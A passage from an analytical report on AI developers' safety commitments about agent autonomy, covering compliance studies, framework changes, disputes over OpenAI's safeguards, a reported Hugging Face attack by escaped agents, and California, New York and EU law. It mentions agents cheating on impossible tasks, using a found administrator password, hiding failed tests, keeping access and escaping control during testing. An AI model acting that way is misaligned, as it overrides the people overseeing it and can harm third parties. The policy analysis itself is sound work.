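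THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft puts human control before capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

The duty to fail would matter a great deal to the shop. Suppose that on the third day the agent's credentials don't open the payment system, which it needs for the move. The agent then finds a working administrator's password in an old configuration file. A model trained only to finish the job might use the password. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent should leave the payment system alone and report that it could not finish. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faced a similar choice, since many of them had impossible tasks and looked for a way to cheat.

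As Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, Microsoft was still collecting comments on the draft and had not used it in training. The draft also covers only Microsoft's in-house models, which *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) calls MAI. If Microsoft sells the shop an agent built on another company's model, the code would not apply to that model even in 2027.

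A final version would still be weaker than a permission setting. If the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete backups, the backups are safe from it even if it behaves badly. A rule of conduct works only as well as the agent has been trained to follow it, which testers have to measure. But it can cover situations nobody thought to block, like the forgotten password.

### Whether everyday limits belong in a safety framework

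Companies can reply that a framework for catastrophic risk is the wrong place to limit agents already in use. Most agents do harmless and useful work, and a committee that had to approve every office assistant would have less time to assess the risk of biological weapons. Anthropic says it wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It also argues that requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers rules that focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and step in.

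Much of this argument is right. The low share of irreversible actions supports it, and so does the Frontier Model Forum's warning that tired users click through approval requests. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from less friction, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A general ban on week-long runs would stop a lot of useful work and prevent very few disasters.

However, the shop's agent fails Anthropic's own test, because nobody is monitoring it for the shop or ready to step in at three in the morning. Anthropic offers the test as advice to product makers and regulators and has not promised to apply it to its own products. The reply would be more convincing if companies firmly promised elsewhere to keep the limits they leave out of their frameworks, but those limits mostly appear as defaults.

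It also assumes that the harm stays with one customer. That is reasonable for a misunderstood instruction, but less reasonable for a fault in the model, which every customer's agent may share. Suppose a new model has learned to hide failed tests, and 100,000 businesses let it work unsupervised in the same week. Each business would see at most a minor problem with its own software, and only the developer could notice the pattern. If the hidden fault were a tendency to keep access after a job ended, the combined effect could matter for loss of control even though no single agent came near a threshold.

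The evidence on the companies' motives is mixed. As defenders of the promises would expect, OpenAI began monitoring Astra's work for customers when the model became more dangerous, even though this took significant computing power. Approval settings fit the critics' account better, since they depend on what product teams offer and what users get used to.

Customers and product teams could reasonably set budgets and approval prompts, while developers publicly commit to monitor whole runs of their most capable models, keep a working way to stop them, and reassess the risk before loosening default permissions. OpenAI already monitors whole runs for Astra. None of the four texts clearly requires developers to reassess the risk before loosening permissions, although Anthropic's usage data suggest that looser permissions could give agents much more autonomy without a new model.

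## How consistently companies have kept their promises

The public record contains few proven breaches of company promises, partly because so many of the promises are vague. On autonomy, companies have more often kept a promise in a way that achieves very little, or changed it before they had to act on it.

### The White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough check of whether companies kept those commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One indicator covers programmes for detecting insider threats, for example, and another covers the subjects that a company's red-teaming must include. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes.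 Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters and settled the rest with their colleagues.

Wang and colleagues found an average score of 53 percent across the sixteen companies, although their abstract gives 54. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

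The totals give very little information about autonomy. Self-replication is one of five subjects within a single indicator, so a company could ignore it and still score 29 out of 30. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point. A longer version of the study reports finding no evidence that Amazon tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. Google did not earn the point because its published red-teaming left out tool use. Companies averaged 35 percent on red-teaming as a whole.

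Even the points the researchers awarded are hard to interpret. They justify Anthropic's point by citing its red-teaming on national security, weapons, and trust and safety, none of which is about replication. Elsewhere they credit Anthropic with publishing the results of replication tests, so the point is probably deserved, but the score doesn't show how much replication testing Anthropic did.

Meta has come closest to admitting a breach. A year after the first companies signed the July 2023 commitments, Transformer reported that neither Microsoft nor Meta appeared to test its models for self-replication. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company didn't test for it specifically, but said it did assess autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor. That is a weak substitute, because replication takes more than hacking. Meta might have had a better defence in the commitments' wording,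 which covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier.

Anyone can check scores based on public documents, and they show which companies are willing to give evidence. But a zero may mean that a company did the work privately. This is quite likely for the security of model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief, or help a model copy itself out. The average score for weight security was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

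A company can also earn a point without doing the work well. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, yet Transformer cites a Washington Post article in which a whistleblower said OpenAI planned the GPT-4o launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI had rushed the internal testing through in a week. If that account is right, the testing OpenAI had promised was mainly a formality.

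The scoring was also generous in places. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically got all four points for watermarking. Without those points, Cohere would fall from 43 percent to 35, and Anthropic from 80 to 77.

It is even harder to tell whether the promises changed what companies did. Every company published its models' capabilities, but doing so also helps market the models. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a closer fit with the early signatories' existing business practices. If so, high scores may partly reflect what companies would have done without signing.

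### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

The Seoul signatories each promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025, which is much easier to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one when they signed, so this part required nothing new of them. Meta and Amazon published theirs in the month of the deadline.

METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks as of December 2025. Ten were among the sixteen original signatories, so between five and ten of the sixteen met the deadline. The other two were Magic and Nvidia, so at most two of the four companies that joined later had published one.

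The six original signatories missing from METR's list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Unless METR overlooked their documents, they broke a clear promise to publish by a set date and still hadn't published ten months later. METR may be using a stricter standard, since the Frontier Model Forum had put the number at more than a dozen in June. Some of the six might also reply that they had no frontier model to write a framework for, though Nvidia published one in the same position.

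The Seoul text requires companies to set thresholds as well as publish a document. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but not in those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. At the end of 2025, eight of the sixteen original signatories had a framework with capability thresholds. Cohere and Naver may not have broken their promise, because the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on how people use a model.

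Of those eight companies, G42 and Meta had nothing on autonomy at the time. That left six of the sixteen with a framework that both set capability thresholds and covered automated research or loss of control. The promise did not require companies to cover autonomy, so this count reflects how little it required as much as how well companies kept it.

### What companies report about themselves

OpenAI published a report on its own progress, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, just before the French summit. It lists autonomy among the risks the company tracked and restates the limits on release and development from the 2023 draft framework. OpenAI also cites its work with outside testers and a board committee that can delay releases as evidence of progress. It did not go through the Seoul commitments one by one or name any that it had missed.

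The February report was out of date within about two months. OpenAI had told readers that it was revising the framework, and in April 2025 it moved replication to a research category, where no result requires the company to stop. A government that had taken the report as proof of a limit on self-replicating models would then have been relying on a limit that no longer applied.

OpenAI did not break its promise by doing this. It had never reported a model at the "Critical" level for autonomy, and under the Seoul text companies can change their approach if they explain why. UK AISI's tests in 2025 also suggested that models were still some way from being able to replicate autonomously, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have made the change to exempt a particular model. But its duty to stop had never been tested when the company dropped it.

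Anthropic has been more willing to list its failures. In October 2024, a year after publishing its first policy, Anthropic named four ways in which it had fallen short of the full letter of the text:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy first, which one reading of the text required. Anthropic considered the new test a better one.
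- It ran some evaluations without basic techniques for getting a model's best work, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one risk area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the three-day delay, but the weak testing technique is more worrying. It makes a model look less capable than it is, and the policy required stricter safeguards only for models that scored high enough on the tests. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps.

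Some of the remedies made the rules easier to follow. Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the old deadline encouraged rushed work. One of the two general lessons it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility. That may be right, but relaxing a rule reduces future lapses without making the company any safer.

Outsiders could hardly have discovered most of these problems, so Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. It has also kept at least one promise directly about autonomy. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

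Two weeks after that report came out, however, Anthropic replaced its whole policy and dropped the commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready. The timing looks worse than OpenAI's in 2025, because Anthropic was by then struggling to rule out that its models had reached one of its research thresholds. Anthropic explained the change openly, but outsiders who had relied on the commitment lost it just as it was becoming relevant.

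Companies' own accounts of their compliance also need checking against the text of the commitments. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments. They disagree with Meta's claim that it met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, because they gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public.

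### OpenAI's coding model and long-range autonomy

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cyberattacks. At that level, its framework called for extra safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages research inside the company. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

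OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined "High" hacking skill with long-range autonomy. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is the best evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote there that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous and could suggest that the safeguards applied regardless of how autonomous the model was. It promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

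OpenAI also said that an automated system reviewed what the model did inside the company, but only after the fact, so it could not prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a "Safeguards Report" on internal use, which describes its protections for a high-risk model.

OpenAI very probably broke its promise if the Midas Project read the framework correctly. Under OpenAI's reading, whether it complied depends on the model's long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure well. It admitted that it had no robust tests for this ability and relied on stand-ins such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The system card also reports that US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking problems after tens of hours of analysis. This makes OpenAI's confidence less convincing, though it doesn't prove that the model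 could plan and carry out a long operation without direction.

The critics have the stronger case on the wording. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and a 2025 critique of the framework, published well before this dispute, read the requirement in much the same way. A drafting mistake is still plausible, and OpenAI raised the problem itself. But the Midas Project is right that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Instead, OpenAI interpreted an unclear promise in its own favour.

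The complaint has not led to a public ruling. California's attorney general, whose office enforces a state law requiring companies to follow their frameworks, would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the founder of the Midas Project told Nolan that the models responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI's February defence would be much harder to use for those models because they had worked independently for days.

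### Missing risk tiers and undisclosed incidents

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, commits the company to assign each new model a risk tier for loss of control and three other categories. In September, the Midas Project complained that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview (June), GPT-5.6 (July) and GPT-6 Astra (September) listed no tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

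OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, and that the Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed these models, remained the foundation of its approach. That doesn't answer the complaint about loss of control, because the framework has no category for it. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test that summer, and the missing tier would have been the only formal rating of the loss-of-control risk.

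Anyone can settle this dispute by looking for the tiers in the system cards, without having to judge a model's abilities. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. It had also called its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", which might explain some hesitation about publishing those but is a poor excuse for leaving out the other three categories. Of all the complaints about OpenAI's promises on autonomy, this one looks most like a plain failure to keep a promise.

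On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, having subpoenaed the company in September. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had got out.

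According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson, who said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. A court has yet to test the allegations.

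If the figures are right, about two thirds of the incidents were missing from the public record. That alone would not break any of the joint commitments, because none requires a company to publish every loss of control. But it would be a serious problem for studies that score companies on what they disclose, especially as OpenAI scored highest in the White House study. The number of incidents doesn't show that OpenAI is worse than its competitors, because a company that looks hard for incidents will find more, and investigators have not published comparable figures for the others.

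### The disputed end of the preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biology and hacking. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

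The disagreement is partly about what to call this arrangement. The Seoul commitments require companies to assign roles and sufficient resources to safety work, but not to keep any particular department, so the change did not break them. However, OpenAI's February 2025 progress report had named the preparedness team as part of the structure that would uphold its commitments. If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI dismantled a team it had offered to governments as evidence of good faith.

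TNW makes a fair argument for the new arrangement. Warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, and specialists who sit with the engineers may find it easier to get something done about them. OpenAI also gave Astra its provisional "Critical" rating about a week after the reported change, so it could still make an expensive decision.

The split may be riskier for autonomy than for biology. The leaders OpenAI mentioned cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. Replication combines hacking, fraud and technical skill, so it doesn't fall wholly within any one of those areas. A single team with a broad remit would be more likely to notice a model that was moderately good at all the steps.

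### Independent grades

A company can score well in one independent assessment and poorly in another because they measure different things. Anthropic scored 80 percent in the White House study but only 34 percent in SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks. SaferAI graded the quality of the written promises, while the White House study graded how much public evidence companies gave of keeping some older promises.

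A grade for the quality of a company's promise can't measure how consistently the company keeps it. A company that falls short of an ambitious framework might still do more for safety than one that perfectly follows a very weak framework. The White House study has the opposite weakness, because it gives companies credit for evidence of an activity without assessing whether the activity was enough.

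The Future of Life Institute's index comes closer to judging conduct, since its panel considered companies' retreats from their pledges to pause. But the grades depend on the experts' judgment and mostly public information. The panel's evidence also stops in early June 2026, so it excludes the Hugging Face attack, the absent risk tiers and the Astra rating, which are some of the most useful evidence about whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

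### Consistency by company and by type of promise

| Promise | Company | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give significant attention to self-replication in testing | Meta | Said in 2024 that it did not specifically test for it | Probably broken, unless its models were out of scope |
| Publish a framework by February 2025 | Six Seoul signatories | Absent from METR's list in December 2025 | Apparently broken |
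| Evaluate models every three months | Anthropic | Finished three days late | Broken, with little effect |
| Write sabotage reports for more capable models | Anthropic | Published one for Claude Opus 4.6 | Kept |
| Stop development at "Critical" autonomy | OpenAI | Removed replication from the tracked risks in April 2025 | Changed before it fell due |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Anthropic | Dropped the commitment in February 2026 | Changed before it fell due |
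| Add misalignment safeguards at "High" hacking skill | OpenAI | Released a model without them, citing ambiguous wording | Disputed |
| Assign risk tiers to each new model | OpenAI | Published none with three releases in 2026 | Apparently broken |
| Apply stricter safeguards at "Critical" hacking skill | OpenAI | Paused work on Astra that fell short | Kept, on a lenient reading |

OpenAI has the most uneven record of the large companies. It ranked first in the White House study, and Fortune (2026) reports that it accepted tighter security over Astra, which it described as "substantial engineering work". It also has the most serious unresolved complaints. This is partly because it has made more detailed promises than most companies and has faced an investigation that others have not.

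Anthropic has been more open about its lapses, and the ones it admitted were mostly small, but it gave up its most demanding promise. Meta's record on self-replication is poor, though its 2026 framework covers loss of control. Outsiders have much less evidence about Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The White House study found gaps in what they published about red-teaming. But nobody has examined their conduct on autonomy as closely as OpenAI's, so the shortage of complaints is weak evidence that they do better.

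Companies have been fairly reliable about running the tests and publishing the documents they promised, but less reliable about making the tests thorough and including every required item. Their record on safeguards is mixed. OpenAI acted on its "Critical" threshold for hacking but avoided a safeguard linked to autonomy by reading the rule narrowly. Anthropic and OpenAI changed their strongest promises about autonomy, which would have required them to stop, before any model triggered them, so those promises have no compliance record.

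This record is closer to what critics expected than to what defenders hoped for, although Anthropic's admissions and the Astra restrictions support the defenders. It also counts against the expectation that companies do better where outsiders can check. Anyone could see that six Seoul signatories had no framework on METR's list and that OpenAI's system cards contained no risk tiers, but this achieved little because nobody who noticed the gaps could make the companies fill them.

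## Whether the promises survive competition, and what law adds

Strict limits on agents cost a company money, and it may lose customers to rivals without them. Much of the benefit, such as fewer accidents and less public anger, goes to the whole industry. A company can therefore sincerely want every developer to keep strict limits and still have a reason to loosen its own.

### A game with two developers

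Suppose two companies sell similar agents and each makes a profit of $10 billion a year. Both have their agents ask for approval before doing anything risky. If only one of them drops this rule, its agents get more done and it takes $4 billion of profit from the other. But agents without the rule also cause accidents, and customers and lawmakers blame the whole industry, so each company that loosens costs both of them $3 billion. One company's profit then depends on both choices:

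| | Rival keeps its limits | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps its limits** | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| **Company loosens** | $11 billion | $4 billion |

Whatever its rival does, a company makes $1 billion more by loosening. Both companies therefore loosen, and each makes $4 billion when it could have made $10 billion. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The real outcome is worse, because the table leaves out the harm to everyone else.

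A penalty would change the result if companies expected it to cost them more than the $1 billion they gain. If a regulator caught one violation in four, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion.

The companies could also make their promises conditional, so that each keeps its limits only as long as the other does. A company that loosens its limits can then expect its rival to follow, so it is choosing between $10 billion if both keep their limits and $4 billion if both loosen them. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing.

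Visibility helps a lot over several years, but by itself it does nothing in a single year, because loosening is still profitable. A company that loosens gains $1 billion once, then loses $6 billion every year after its rival responds. Loosening is therefore a bad deal unless the company values each year's profits at less than a seventh of the previous year's. It might do so if it expects the first developer to automate AI research to pull permanently ahead, since a rival that has lost the race can't retaliate.

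The figures are invented, and the answer depends on them. If accidents cost the company responsible more than $4 billion, it would keep its limits whatever its rival did. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might persuade a company that accidents are that expensive.

Customers and rivals can see whether a product asks for approval, but not how much access agents have inside a company. Competition gives companies a reason to hide that access, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment showed. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had.

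### What the companies promise about rivals

According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy has always had some kind of exception for competitors. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 exception was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then also press the US government to regulate.

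The promise to pause was therefore conditional long before Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. GovAI's researchers think Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it. They also point out that before the rewrite, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For instance, Anthropic used to commit to security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model's weights, and now recommends it for the industry as a whole. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

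An appendix to Anthropic's version 3.0 sets out what the company will do in three situations:

- If Anthropic has a model that crosses its automated research threshold, or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
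- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety. It will delay until it can.
- If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The second of these is the conditional promise from the game, and it is sensible. The appendix does not require a delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, the situation people worry about most. The standard of evidence also makes the duty to match competitors unlikely to apply. If Anthropic had four such rivals and was 80 percent sure about each independently, it would be only 41 percent sure about all four.

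A later version of the appendix adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside these three. This is a statement of intent, and an outsider would struggle to show that the company had not strongly considered a pause.

The appendix became relevant in practice in November 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that it had met the research threshold. Anthropic probably still had no duty to delay, because OpenAI was automating its own research quickly and Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. If it had no such duty, its pause on new releases at the end of that month went further than the policy required.

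Anthropic must also explain its decision if it releases a model partly because rivals' models are already dangerous. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, which must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements won't stop a release, but they make it harder for Anthropic to justify one by pointing to its rivals.

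OpenAI's 2025 framework has a matching clause. If another developer releases a model at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that risk area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

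OpenAI intends these conditions to prevent a race to the bottom, and rivals would see any change because OpenAI must announce it. But if every company adopted the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. The clause is also a poor fit for loss of control, because one escaped model doesn't make a second one harmless. OpenAI would find it difficult to argue in good faith that weaker containment added no meaningful risk. OpenAI's framework sets no required safeguards for replication, so there are none to lower.

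### Does stopping alone lower the risk?

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do. If careful companies stopped while others continued, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation had not yet arisen.

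One company's pause would leave the world no safer only if the other companies became more dangerous as a result. If four companies each had a 1 percent chance per year of letting a dangerous agent escape, the total would be about 4 percent. If one stopped and nothing else changed, the total would fall to about 3 percent. To bring it back to 4 percent, each of the other three would have to become a third more dangerous, perhaps because they hired the careful company's researchers or lost access to its safety work. This could happen, but Anthropic asserts the effect in its policy without estimating its size.

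GovAI's researchers think the collective problem is real, but they see several drawbacks in Anthropic's response. A company that stopped would credibly signal that the danger was serious, which might push governments to act. A company that judged the risk unacceptable but defended the release in a report would have much less effect. Other companies may also use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. The researchers add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it than it has.

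They still favoured the change, because if Anthropic had kept the promise and then used its exception, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred an honest statement of what the company will do. However, they also suggested modest promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain level of ability. This is a good criticism, because the collective problem explains why a company won't promise to stop indefinitely, but not why it can't make less demanding promises.

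Other critics doubt that the companies should be making this judgement at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic is winning the race it warns about and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he argues that a leader can also pull others towards safer practices. When new employees say they joined because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then take much more interest in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this tactic but thinks the strategy encourages rivals to race for more powerful AI as well as for better safety.

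The pauses of 2026 show that a company can stop some of its work without waiting for its competitors, but they don't show whether it would keep that work paused for a year while a rival overtook it.

### What the law adds

California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the companies' frameworks into legal duties. The main gain is that a company now faces legal risk if it ignores its own published framework. The laws do much less to limit directly what an agent may do.

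California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Catastrophic risks include a model evading the control of its developer or user, as well as cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. These risks count as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

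SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. It also gives lawyers a reason to limit what the binding text promises, because the state can enforce every specific promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements, which could help it argue that the state can't enforce those practices. OpenAI's exploratory tiers for loss of control are in its compliance document, so the state may have a stronger claim to enforce them.

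SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, but its definition of such incidents has gaps. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts even without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and began in a hacking test, so it is debatable whether it qualifies.

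New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Large developers must publish a framework, comply with it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have limited companies' conduct directly by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature removed the ban in their final deal.

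Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. They must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and proceed with a model only if its risk is within that limit. The companies still set the limit, as they do under the Seoul commitments, but a regulator can question it. If a model copies its own weights out of the company, the developer has five days to send the regulator a first report, which is the clearest legal duty about replication in any of the three texts.

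| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What companies publish** | Framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Similar to California | Summaries where needed; full documents go to the EU's AI Office |
| **Must they follow their own framework?** | Yes | Yes | Signatories commit to; the Act itself binds all providers |
| **What they report** | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; regular summaries of internal risks | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
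| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Position in December 2026** | In force since January 2026; the attorney general enforces it | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The European Commission has had the power to fine since August 2026 |

Most of these duties concern documents. A company must write, publish and update a framework, and send reports to officials. It must also follow the framework, but this restricts agents only as far as the company chose to restrict them. None of the three laws would limit the online shop's week-long coding agent, for example. The EU goes furthest, because the Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market.

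The penalties also differ greatly in size. In the two-company game, loosening brought in $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation. A fine that small can deter a company only through embarrassment, or if the state counts many violations. Under EU law, a company with $50 billion in revenue could pay up to $1.5 billion, which would outweigh the gain if the company thought its chance of paying was above two in three.

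Another weakness of the American laws is that they identify frontier models by the computing power used in training. A company with more efficient training methods could build an equally capable model below the threshold of 10^26 operations. If the company has also trained a model above the threshold, it still needs a framework, but California's duties to publish a report at release and to report incidents would not cover the smaller model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

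Enforcement has barely begun. California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is the most prominent American test so far, and no court has ruled on it yet. Until courts rule on a case like this, companies won't know how strictly a judge would read phrases like "sufficiently minimized".

### Shared rules for slowing down

By the autumn of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for rules that would also bind their rivals. Lehane wrote on 9 September that companies need shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and that safety requirements should come first when they conflict with faster progress. OpenAI wants binding federal rules for only the few best-resourced laboratories. Until Congress acts, OpenAI supports similar laws in many states, which Congress could later adopt as the national standard.

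One of its proposals would require a developer to notify another organisation promptly in writing if a model breaks through that organisation's security without permission and gains access to its protected data or systems. This would fill a gap that the summer's attack exposed, because California's incident reports go to the state, which doesn't guarantee that the victim will find out.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies set common limits using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, along with other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a given level until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. This is an if-then commitment with the same condition for every company. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing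 Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still train a far more capable agent. But companies rarely share this kind of data, so even an imperfect measure gives them more information about each other than they had before.

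Anthropic calls its approach "pacing". In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, joint action by democratic governments and industry to control the pace, and talks with China alongside continued export controls. Anthropic promised to use such evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, and had begun working with them by November. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would continue. His November essay calls for legislation that includes a "speed limit" to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight.

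Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026) develop the last of these in detail in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals. In their example, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66 percent of computing power to 20 percent, while 51 percent goes to serving customers.

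Dean and Larsen admit that companies could cheat on the basic version, for instance by mislabelling jobs. They think extra checks could keep the error to about 6 percent. If so, a cut of 46 percentage points would be easy to verify, though a small breach of the limit might not be. A rule on total research computing would also cover what OpenAI did in August, when researchers moved most of the chips freed from Astra to other models.

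The White House took a looser approach. On 29 September, companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The White House was considering making it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

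### Anthropic's draft bill

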